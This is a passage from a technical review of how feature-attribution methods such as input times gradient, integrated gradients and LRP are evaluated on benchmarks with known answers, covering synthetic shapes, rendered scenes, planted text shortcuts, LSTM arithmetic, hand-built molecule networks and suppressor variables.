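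This removes one circularity but introduces another, because occlusion is defined as the change in output after removing a part. Occlusion would therefore score perfectly if it removed the same parts in the same way. The scores that Lee and colleagues derive from resetting inputs have the same bias. By that standard, input times gradient is exact for x₁x₂ and Shapley values are wrong. For the additive function of Mamalakis and colleagues, removal, integration and Shapley values all give the same contributions, but only because the function excludes the interactions on which they disagree.

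## Tests on artificial images with known answers

A single pixel rarely means anything by itself, so its correct score is harder to specify than that of a number in a table. Researchers who want known answers for images usually draw the pictures themselves and record which shape decides the output. The scores should then fall on that shape. Tests on images also use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and are often deep enough to have noisy gradients.

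### Circles against squares

The artificial shapes on which Mamalakis and colleagues shifted the zero point come from a larger test. Each picture is 65 by 65 pixels, and every pixel is 0 or 1. The 1s form circular and square frames that vary randomly in number, size and position and never overlap. A convolutional network learned from 450,000 pictures to decide whether the circles or the squares covered more pixels. It classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 new pictures correctly.

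Let Y be the number of pixels in squares minus the number in circles. Relative to a blank picture, each pixel in a square adds 1 to Y, each pixel in a circle subtracts 1, and the background adds nothing. An explanation of the answer "squares" should therefore give positive scores to the squares and negative scores to the circles.

This rule fixes the total for each frame, but dividing that total equally among the frame's pixels is a convention. Whether a pixel is part of a square depends on its neighbours, as the paper acknowledges. A network might recognise squares mainly by their corners, and a method that correctly gave the corners more credit would then score lower.

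Mamalakis and colleagues discuss a few explanations in detail and give approximate correlations with the correct scores.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Composite LRP, with relevance divided evenly in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Input times gradient (equal to LRP-z here) | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
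| LRP with positive terms only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

They report a similar ordering across many pictures but do not print those figures.

The positive-only rule in the last row found the frames but gave them all the same sign, so it did only about as well as a heatmap that copied the picture, with a score of 1 on every frame pixel. For the example picture with 270 square pixels and 180 circle pixels, such a copy would have a correlation of 0.19 with the correct scores. For the other example, with 255 square pixels and 342 circle pixels, the correlation would be 0.14.

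The test provides little evidence about whether multiplying by the input helps. Every pixel is 0 or 1, so the product equals the gradient on the frames and zero elsewhere, where the gradient was already close to zero. The product therefore stayed at 0.5 to 0.6 because of the gradient.

Most of the gradient's signs on the frames were right, but the values were noisy. If each frame pixel's score is the correct ±1 plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the correlation is roughly 1/√(1 + σ²), so a correlation of 0.55 implies a σ of about 1.5. If the noise is also normally distributed, about a quarter of the frame pixels get the wrong sign. But the average over a frame of 180 pixels has an error of only about 1.5/√180, or 0.11. On these assumptions, the product would be unreliable for single pixels but would still show which frames had raised the output.

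### Gradient shattering and the composite rule

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the noise to *gradient shattering*. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) introduced the term to describe how gradients in standard feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. The analysis applies to untrained networks, so it doesn't establish how severe shattering is after training.

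A small example shows how depth can produce such a gradient. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, with slopes of 2 and −2. Passing its output through the same function again gives two peaks with slopes of 4 and −4. After ten rounds there are 512 peaks, and the slope switches between 1,024 and −1,024 about every thousandth of a unit. Near x = 0.7, input times gradient is therefore about 717 or −717, although the output never exceeds 1.

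Integrated gradients would be exact for this function, but on the circles and squares it was no more accurate than input times gradient, so most of the noise there probably did not come from slopes that change along the path. Another possible source is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The gradient reaches the pixels only through that value, so neighbouring pixels can get very different scores. The same value may stay largest as the picture gradually brightens from blank, and averaging along the path would then not remove this noise.

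The composite rule reduces noise in a different way. Under LRP-z, if a unit's two inputs add 10 and −9 to its total, the total is 1, and they get 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. Near-cancellations of this kind can amplify small irregularities at every layer. The positive-only rule is

r_i = Σ_j ((w_ji x_i)⁺ / Σ_k (w_jk x_k)⁺) · r_j,

where ⁺ means that negative terms count as zero. (Some versions also include positive biases in the denominator.) It gives the first input all of the relevance and the second none. Its shares always lie between 0 and 1, so it never amplifies anything. But it also never changes a sign, which is why every frame got the same one.

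Composite LRP uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below. This suits the task because the upper layers presumably compare evidence for squares with evidence for circles, and LRP-z can give the two opposite signs. The positive-only rule then carries each piece of evidence down to the pixels that produced it without adding much noise.

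Composite LRP would work less well if the convolutional layers subtracted one input from another. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the output is 2, and input times gradient gives 3 and −1. The positive-only rule gives 2 and 0, even though setting x₂ to zero would raise the output to 3. The high correlation for composite LRP may therefore depend on the task, in which each pixel belongs to one frame and opposing evidence can be combined near the output.

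Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a network nearly twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, in simulated weather. The maps from the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients were too noisy to interpret. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted wind patterns near the rivers that experts had marked. The researchers attribute the noise to gradient shattering, which is plausible. But this network was trained on only 2,370 images and reached 62% accuracy, so depth was not the only difference. Nobody knows the correct scores for this network, so the clearer maps are not necessarily more accurate.

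### The frames after a shift

For the shift test, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases, as in the digit experiment. This gave the frames the value 0 and the background the value −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients from zero and most versions of LRP gave no score to the interiors of the frames and highlighted their outlines. A new network trained from scratch on the shifted pictures produced very similar maps, so the adjusted biases did not cause this.

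The all-zero reference was now an image filled with frame-coloured pixels, so the scores measured how the dark background around each frame affected the output. Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution produced the same maps as before because they take the range of the inputs from the training data. The version of composite LRP that divides relevance evenly in the lowest layers did too, because it does not use pixel values there.

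In the original encoding, zero happened to mean "no frame", which favoured the product. Rendered scenes and photographs seldom offer such a convenient zero.

### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used more realistic pictures in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each of their 10,000 computer-generated scenes contains 3 to 10 solid objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene records the outline of every object, so it can produce a *mask* that marks the pixels of the sphere.

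Asking about different objects in the same scene tests whether what a method highlights depends on the question. A method that highlights everything conspicuous will do poorly when the mask covers only one of ten objects. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the main comparison uses only the ones it got right.

Arras and colleagues measured agreement with the mask in two ways:

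- *Mass accuracy* is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole picture.
- *Rank accuracy* takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and counts the fraction that lie inside it.

Both measures require one non-negative score per pixel, so combining the three colour channels removes the signs. The study tested ten ways of combining them and several variants of each method, then reported the best result for each method. One variant of input times gradient multiplied the input by the squared gradient, so the result no longer has the units of a contribution.

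| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Mass accuracy, mask of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Multiplying by the input made the results slightly worse in every column. The same happened on complex questions, where mass accuracy for the most selective mask was 0.45 for the gradient and 0.39 for the product. Scores varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, but there were so many questions that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

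The pixel encoding is a more likely explanation. Pixels ran from 0 for black to 1, so the grey background had a value well above zero, and multiplying it by the gradient could produce a large score. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the pixels around a mean of zero would have brought the background's scores close to zero and probably improved the result.

Their results for integrated gradients support this. The figures in the table use the average colour, a grey, as the reference. With a black reference, mass and rank accuracy both fell to 0.27, below the 0.43 and 0.31 for input times gradient, which also uses black. The advantage of integrated gradients in the table therefore seems to come from its reference rather than from averaging the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by each pixel's distance from grey would have tested this directly, but the study did not include it.

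A higher score after such a change would need careful interpretation, because with a reference in the background's own colour, the background gets almost no attribution whatever the network does. This must account for part of the 0.97 that integrated gradients scored with the mask of all objects. The mask of a single object is a stricter test, because subtracting grey does not show which object the question is about.

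### Scores on an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a simpler test of location called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two square blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same pattern of lines. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers blacked out the pattern.

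The gradient was nevertheless large in both blocks. Shah and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell in the uninformative block. This share was much smaller for networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, whose gradients were almost entirely on the digit.

Their explanation is *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one picture also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures that always had the digit in the top block. The gradient then highlighted the digit but not the pattern.

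A simplified version shows the reason. The input is ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 depending on the class. A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers. The gradient is then 1 for each of the five, even though four of them are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a solution of this kind separates the classes by the largest possible margin. The wide networks they trained also had gradients that weighted all five numbers equally.

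Those gradients correctly measure sensitivity, since putting a 1 in any of the five places would change the output. They are misleading only when read as contributions, and here multiplying by the input corrects them completely. If the third number is −1, the products for the first five inputs are 0, 0, −1, 0 and 0.

In BlockMNIST, multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leakage only from black pixels, because the lines in the uninformative block are bright. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but they found that integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all assigned scores to that block, so multiplying by the input probably would not have solved the problem.

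The occlusion result also gives a reason to question the mask. Occlusion scores are measured changes in the output, so if they are above zero in the uninformative block, covering part of the pattern changed the class score. The blackout check showed only that the winning class stayed the same. The pattern may therefore have contributed to the class score the methods were explaining without affecting the decision. In that case, some of the attribution counted as leakage was correct.

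### What a mask of the right object proves

A mask shows where an object is, but not whether it raised or lowered the output, or by how much. On the images of circles and squares, input times gradient, the positive-only LRP rule and a copy of the picture would all have perfect mass accuracy against a mask of all the frames, because all three are zero on the background. But their correlations with the signed answers ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6.

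Ignoring signs can reverse a ranking of methods. The best LRP variant in the rendered scenes used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, with a special rule for the pixels. The same rule came last on the circles and squares. Both results can be right, because the rule locates evidence well but cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

The outline of the object may also differ from the region the network used. Arras and colleagues point out that their masks leave out shadows, which could help the network identify a shape. They checked whether this mattered by asking about colour, which is visible only on the object, and the accuracies barely changed. This is reassuring, but the check uses the attribution methods under test to confirm the masks. Changing the shadows and rerunning the network would be more direct.

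A network may also need only part of an object. Suppose a method gives equal scores to a quarter of the object's pixels and zero to all other pixels. Its mass accuracy is 1. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cosine similarity with the mask, which in this case is √¼, or 0.5. If the network used only that quarter, cosine similarity penalises a correct explanation.

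Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test pictures use new ones. Since the networks still reached about 99% accuracy, the paper treats any score on the background as an error. (Input times gradient was one of ten methods in the study, whose purpose was to compare ways of evaluating heatmaps.)

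The design shows that the background carries no information about the class, but the networks may still have used it, because a model can use an uninformative input to correct an informative one. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, a network also has to use the pixels inside it, and in an empty circle those pixels are background.

A method can also make the opposite error and score the right region for the wrong reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in a second on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score for separating dogs from cats, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated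 the class.

Integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods all highlighted the watermark, both in these networks and in the others. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's relative score, while the type of training explained at most 3%. The scores also dropped substantially when darker colours had the larger numerical values, as expected of methods that multiply by the input. The study tested neither the plain gradient nor input times gradient.

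Some of the credit given to the watermark in the other networks may have been correct. The networks trained without watermarks were less accurate on pictures that had them, with accuracy falling from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the watermark did affect their outputs. The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class are a cleaner comparison, because their accuracy hardly depended on the watermark. Even for these networks, neither accuracy nor a mask of the watermark measures how much the watermark affected the score for a single picture.

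FunnyBirds, a set of images of artificial birds that Domeniconi and colleagues also used, comes closer to measuring that effect. Part of its evaluation removes a beak, wing or other body part, reruns the network and compares the change in output with the importance the attribution method assigned to that part. The result therefore depends on the size of a score as well as its location, but the test favours methods that define a contribution by removal.

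## Tests with planted signals in text, sequences and molecules

A language model represents each *token* (a word or, in many models, a piece of a rare word) by a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers learned in training. A single number in the list usually means nothing by itself, so an attribution method has to combine the scores of all the numbers into one score for the token. How it combines them can matter as much as whether it multiplies the gradient by the input.

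### One score for a whole word

Let x be a word's vector and g the gradient of the output with respect to it. Input times gradient becomes the dot product

x·g = x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + …,

which can be positive or negative. The plain gradient usually becomes a length,

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …),

which is never negative.

If a word has the vector x = (2, 1) and the model is f = 3x₁ − 6x₂, the gradient is g = (3, −6). The dot product of x and g is 6 − 6 = 0, while the length of the gradient is √45, or about 6.7. The dot product correctly gives the word's contribution relative to the zero vector, because f is 0 both there and at x. But no word has the zero vector. Replacing this word with one whose vector is (1, 2) would lower the output from 0 to −9, so its contribution relative to that word is 9.

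In a linear model, the contribution of a vector x relative to a reference vector r is g·(x − r), where g is the gradient. Its absolute value is at most ‖g‖ · ‖x − r‖, so the gradient's length ‖g‖ is the largest change in output per unit of distance in any direction. This length does not depend on a reference point, but it has no sign and is not a share of the output.

Some researchers instead take the mean of the gradient's components, which is −1.5 here. This is hard to justify. If we rotated all the word vectors and adjusted the first layer to undo the rotation, the means would change, even though the model's predictions, the dot products and the gradient lengths would stay the same.

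### Words that decide the label

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a film review in which the word "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by input times gradient. To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted words that determined the label.

They started from three real datasets: short sentences from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set each label by a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three rules:

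- **One word.** Token A means class 0, and token B means class 1.
- **Word in context.** A and B have these meanings only if a third token, C, is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** A before B means class 0, and B before A means class 1.

For the two-word rules, they also put single tokens into some of the other texts without changing the label, so a token alone did not predict it.

They trained two kinds of network on each dataset. *Long short-term memory* networks (LSTMs) process a text one word at a time and carry information forward in memory cells, while BERT, a larger pretrained network, processes all the words together. On new texts whose labels followed the rule, every network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, no better than chance, so the other words could not have revealed the label. Average accuracy on ordinary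 texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

*Precision* here is the share of planted tokens among the one or two highest-scoring tokens, depending on how many tokens the rule uses. The table shows the published figures averaged over the three datasets. Random scores would give a precision of at most 0.10.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
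|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder token | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

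On BERT, the plain gradient beat input times gradient for all nine combinations of dataset and rule. On the LSTM, input times gradient won seven, tied one and lost one. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences may not mean much, but the reversal between architectures is large. The mean of the gradient did badly on both. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported a success rate of only 12% to 13% for finding a single planted word, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to using the mean.

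### Why the plain gradient could win on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, the skip connections that also reduce gradient shattering, make its gradients less noisy. This could explain why the gradient's length works better on BERT than on the LSTM, but not why multiplying the same gradients by the word vectors gives such poor results.

Normalisation is a more likely cause. For each token, BERT adds up three vectors, which represent the word, its position and its segment of the text. It then applies *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

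N(x) = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x).

Doubling x leaves N(x) unchanged, so the output does not respond to a small change along the direction of x, and x·g must be zero however large g is. The same thing happens in the two-dimensional example, but here it applies to every token in the text. Adding the same number to every component of x also leaves N(x) unchanged, so the sum and mean of g's components are both zero.

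If the researchers took the gradient with respect to the summed vectors, before the normalisation, both the dot product and the mean were zero in principle. The scores they ranked would have come only from rounding errors and the tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

Two details of the results fit this account. On BERT, integrated gradients from zero had the same precision as input times gradient, to two decimal places, for every dataset and rule. This held with 100 or 1,000 steps and for both probabilities and raw scores, whereas these choices made a difference on the LSTM. If scaling all the vectors leaves BERT's output unchanged, every point on the path from zero has the same output and, apart from a common factor, the same gradient, so more steps add nothing. Using a placeholder token as the reference instead takes the path in another direction, and precision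 on one-word rules rose from 0.43 to 0.80.

The rankings also look as if they came from rounding errors with an arbitrary sign. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is longer, so they should put the planted word at either the top or the bottom of the list. In the short sentences, input times gradient ranked the single planted word first 29% of the time, but the word's average rank was 17, so its average rank in the other cases must have been about 23 or 24. That is close to last place, because the sentences average about 20 tokens before BERT splits any words.

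This explanation depends on where the researchers took the gradient, and it would not apply to vectors that BERT had already normalised. If it is right, the test shows that the zero vector is a useless reference for such a network, but it gives little evidence about multiplying by the distance from a better reference.

The scoring also gave the gradient's length an advantage, because the length is never negative. A token that counts against the predicted class should get a negative score, which puts it near the bottom of a signed ranking. With an ordered pair, A could count towards class 0 and B towards class 1, even when A comes first and the model predicts class 0. The benchmark would then treat a correct negative score for B as an error.

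### What the planted words establish

The accuracy check is convincing for the one-word rule. Bastings and colleagues also tested planted words that reversed each text's original label, and the results were very similar. Because the rest of the text supported the original label, it is harder to argue that other words deserved the top scores.

The same check proves less for the two-word rules. In the test texts for the context rule, token C is always present, so a network that did not use it could still be 100% accurate. With an ordered pair, the first token alone reveals the label. The training data discourage both shortcuts, because single tokens also appear in texts where they predict nothing, but the reported accuracies do not rule them out. If an LSTM used only one of the two tokens, a method that found just that token would be right but get a precision of 0.5, which is roughly what the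 gradient's length scored.

The perfect scores of input times gradient for one word in an LSTM may also be partly due to how the signal was planted. The invented tokens did not occur in the original data, so the network had to learn their vectors from the new examples. Each training step moves a token's vector along the gradient with respect to that vector. A vector built up from many such steps would tend to line up with the gradient, which makes the dot product large. Ordinary words started from ready-made vectors, so theirs would be less likely to line up. Real shortcuts consist of ordinary words and might therefore be harder for this method to find.

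### Adding and subtracting numbers

Finding the right word does not show that its score has the right size or sign. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested both by training LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. At every step, the input has two channels. The two numbers that count are in the first channel, and the others are in the second, as in this invented example:

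| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Second channel | 0.7 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correct sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Relative to zero, the contributions are 0.8 at step 2, −0.6 at step 4, and zero elsewhere. The channel indicates which numbers count toward the sum. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) explains that a separate marker would have needed its own score, and the correct value of that score would have been unknown.

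A network that solves the addition perfectly adds up the first channel. Its gradient is (1, 0) at every step, so the length is 1 everywhere, including at steps that contributed nothing. As in the ten-number example behind BlockMNIST, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives the contributions 0, 0.8, 0, −0.6 and 0. Arras and colleagues used the squared length of the gradient and left the results out of their table because they were poor. This example shows that more training data would not have improved them.

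Each network had one memory cell and 17 adjustable weights. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14, where the mean squared error was below 0.0001. The numbers could be positive or negative in the addition task but were all positive in the subtraction task, so the subtraction scores should have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second.

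| Method | Addition: correlation with each number | Subtraction: correlation with each number | Subtraction: share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Above 0.999 for both | 0.979, −0.988 | 98% |
| Occlusion | Above 0.999 for both | 0.990, −0.690 | 25% |
| LRP, gates receive nothing | Above 0.999 for both | 0.985, −0.993 | 99% |
| LRP, gates receive a proportional share | 0.008, 0.101 | 0.031, −0.084 | 15% |
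| Contextual decomposition | Above 0.999 for both | −0.259, −0.500 | 49% |

Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the network's internal values into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else. It failed on subtraction, perhaps because it approximates the gates with linear functions.

Gates are the parts of an LSTM that control its memory. The content of a memory cell at step *t* is

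c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · z_t,

where z_t is the new information, the input gate i_t determines how much of it enters, and the forget gate f_t determines how much of the old content stays. Because the gates multiply other values, the equality between LRP-z and input times gradient in ReLU networks does not carry over. A rule for LRP has to decide how to divide relevance between a gate and the signal it controls. Giving all of it to the signal worked, and the other rules that Arras and colleagues tried did not.

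Subtraction is harder than addition because the network has to track which number came first. Occlusion failed here even though it measures actual changes in the output. Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks had always received two relevant numbers in training and behaved unpredictably when one was missing. If so, occlusion correctly described how these networks respond to an incomplete sequence, but that response was not part of the rule. Input times gradient never runs the network on such a sequence.

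Input times gradient is exact for any linear function, and the correct answers here are linear in the two numbers. Its good result therefore shows only that the gates of a tiny LSTM do not necessarily spoil this exactness. Arras and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on more complex problems.

The memory cell multiplies information from an early step by every later forget gate, so little of it may remain at the end of a long sequence. If every gate is 0.9, about 0.5% of the original amount is left after 50 steps. In their derivation, which leaves out connections from earlier outputs to new information, the LRP score of an early step contains the same product of gates. A low score for an early word is therefore correct if the network has forgotten it, but the word may still have carried information about the target.

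### Molecules and hand-built networks

Molecules can also provide known answers, because a rule about a molecule's structure can determine its label. The correct explanation then highlights the atoms in the rule. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) introduced tasks of this kind, including one that requires both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen). The usual model is a *graph neural network*, in which atoms are points, bonds are links, and each layer passes messages between neighbouring atoms. However, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) point out in *WOMBAT* that a trained network isn't guaranteed to use the atoms in the rule, and may use others that happen to accompany them.

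*WOMBAT* uses 14 graph networks whose weights were set by hand instead of trained, so that each one detects a particular *motif*, a small arrangement of atoms and bonds. The researchers tested each network on more than 5 million real molecules without the motif, and on molecules with it, and found no errors. An atom should receive a high attribution score if it belongs to the motif.

Each network ends by combining the results for all the atoms. Let q_i be a number that is positive only if atom *i* has all the required features. The researchers tried two ways of combining these numbers:

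r₁ = max(q₁, q₂, …), and

r₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − q₁) · ReLU(1 − q₂) · …).

Both give a positive output if any atom passes. The table shows the average probability that an atom in the motif outranks one outside it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. For the gradient methods, each atom's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its input features.

| Method | With r₁ | With r₂ |
|---|---|---|
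| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Multiplying by the input made almost no difference. With r₁, the maximum passes the gradient to only one atom's q_i. If a molecule contains the motif twice, only one copy gets credit, which lowers the scores of all three gradient methods. The Shapley estimates came from at most 100 molecules per motif, so they are less certain than the other results.

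With r₂, the single gradient fails because of saturation. On a real molecule with the motif, some q_i is at least 1, so ReLU(1 − q_i) is 0 and the output is 1. The function is flat when q_i is above 1, and software normally sets the slope to zero at the ReLU's kink, where q_i is exactly 1. Lowering q_i below 1 would reduce the output, but the gradient does not reflect this. Every atom therefore gets a score of zero, with or without multiplying by the input.

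### Atoms that are partly present

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline was nearly perfect with r₂, but it made errors for three motifs. For one of them, it ranked an atom outside the motif too high in 173 of 1,137 molecules. Because Matuszek and colleagues chose every weight themselves, they could trace the cause of these errors.

This motif includes a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons. Some molecules have a fourth carbon on the same nitrogen, which the motif doesn't require. The network has one route for nitrogens with three carbons and another for nitrogens with four. The detector for four carbons adds up one message per carbon and subtracts 3. Each message is the product of two atoms' features and a bond's feature. When integrated gradients scales all the inputs by a factor α, each message becomes α³, and the detector's output is

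ReLU(4α³ − 3).

It starts to rise when α passes about 0.91, where it already shuts down the route for three carbons but the route for four isn't yet fully active. Near this transition, a small change in the fourth carbon affects the network's output, so the carbon gets a score. The network gives the right answer when the carbon is fully present or fully absent. It is sensitive to the carbon only when the carbon is partly present, which doesn't occur in any molecule.

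The researchers deliberately used the same effect to make integrated gradients fail. They built two networks to detect a motif consisting of a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The networks made the same predictions on real molecules, but one had extra layers that passed redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for every tested molecule in the simpler network, but for only 7.6% of them in the other. Networks that compute the same function have the same integrated gradients, but these two differ on the fractional molecules along the path.

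### When zero means oxygen

Even when a network's weights are known, people can disagree about the correct contributions. Matuszek and colleagues built another network for a version of the fluorine and carbonyl task, using a standard type of graph layer. It made no errors on about a million molecules, but the average ranking score was 0.788 for the gradient and 0.708 for both input times gradient and integrated gradients. Only the gradient ever ranked the atoms perfectly, and it did so in 3 of 9,999 molecules.

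The network first converts each atom's type into a vector, and the vector for oxygen is all zeros. An atom whose input features are all set to zero gets the same vector, so the rest of the network treats a missing atom and an oxygen atom identically. Relative to a missing atom, the oxygen contributes nothing, and input times gradient and integrated gradients correctly give it a score of zero. The benchmark counts this as an error because the rule requires an oxygen there.

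The plain gradient does highlight the oxygen, because changing the input features for other elements would change the output. For example, making the atom partly carbon would weaken the signal for a carbonyl group. Matuszek and colleagues regard this success as apparently accidental, but the network's output does depend on the atom being oxygen rather than another element. Although this is a sensitivity and not a contribution, it would be useful to someone planning to substitute one element for another.

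Both methods missed the atom attached to the fluorine. The network needs an atom there to receive the fluorine's message, but that atom's element makes no difference. Scores for an atom's features cannot easily show that its position in the structure matters.

### Planting a signal or building the model

Researchers can plant a signal in the data and still use an ordinary architecture and training method. They know which signal predicts the label, but they have to infer what the network learned. Accuracy can show that a network needs the signal, but not that it uses every part of it. In the shortcut study, researchers could check the two-word rules more directly by removing one planted token from a text and rerunning the trained network.

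Building the network removes this uncertainty but makes the result depend on the builder's choices. Changing one formula at the end of the *WOMBAT* networks lowered the score of input times gradient from 0.971 to chance, although both versions detected the motifs without error. Results for the logical OR in *XAI-Units* depended on similar choices. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark mainly to rank methods, since it can show how a method fails but not how often it fails that way in trained networks.

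## Inputs a model uses although they are unrelated to the target

An input that carries no information about the target on its own can still improve a model's predictions if the model uses it to subtract noise from another input. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of a photograph's background, which a model can use to gauge the lighting and correct the brightness of the object in front. An attribution method that describes this model correctly will give the background a score, which will mislead anyone who assumes that scored inputs carry information about what the object is.

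### Subtracting noise

Let the target z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be noise that has a mean of zero and is independent of z. The model has two inputs:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d.

The first input, x₁, is a noisy measurement of the target z. The second, x₂, contains only the noise, so x₂ alone predicts z no better than guessing. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals z.

At z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the gradient is (1, −1), so the products of input and gradient are 3 and −2. They add up to the output, 1. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero reference all give the same two scores because the model is linear. It has none of the curvature or interactions that caused the errors in earlier examples.

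The products also grow with the noise. At d = 100 they are 101 and −100, although the output is still 1 and the gradient hasn't changed.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A marker in the body indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

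### Activation patterns

Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then draw maps of the weights. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argue that these are not maps of brain activity. Training sets the weights both to amplify the signal and to cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a weight's value how much of it is due to each. The weights are therefore useful in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which needs only an accurate estimate of the patient's mental state, but they don't show a surgeon where a brain function originates.

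In one example, two classes have different averages on the first channel and the same average on the second. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Both weights are positive, so neither the size nor the sign of the weights identifies the second channel as the suppressor.

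Their remedy is to reverse the direction of the model. The classifier calculates an output from the inputs, f = Σ w_i x_i. The reversed model describes each input as a multiple of that output plus a remainder,

x_i = a_i f + ε_i,

where ε_i is uncorrelated with f and all variables have a mean of zero. Taking the covariance of both sides with f gives

a_i = Cov(x_i, f) / Var(f).

The numbers a_i form the *activation pattern*. Since f is a sum of the inputs weighted by w, the pattern is a = Cw / Var(f), where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

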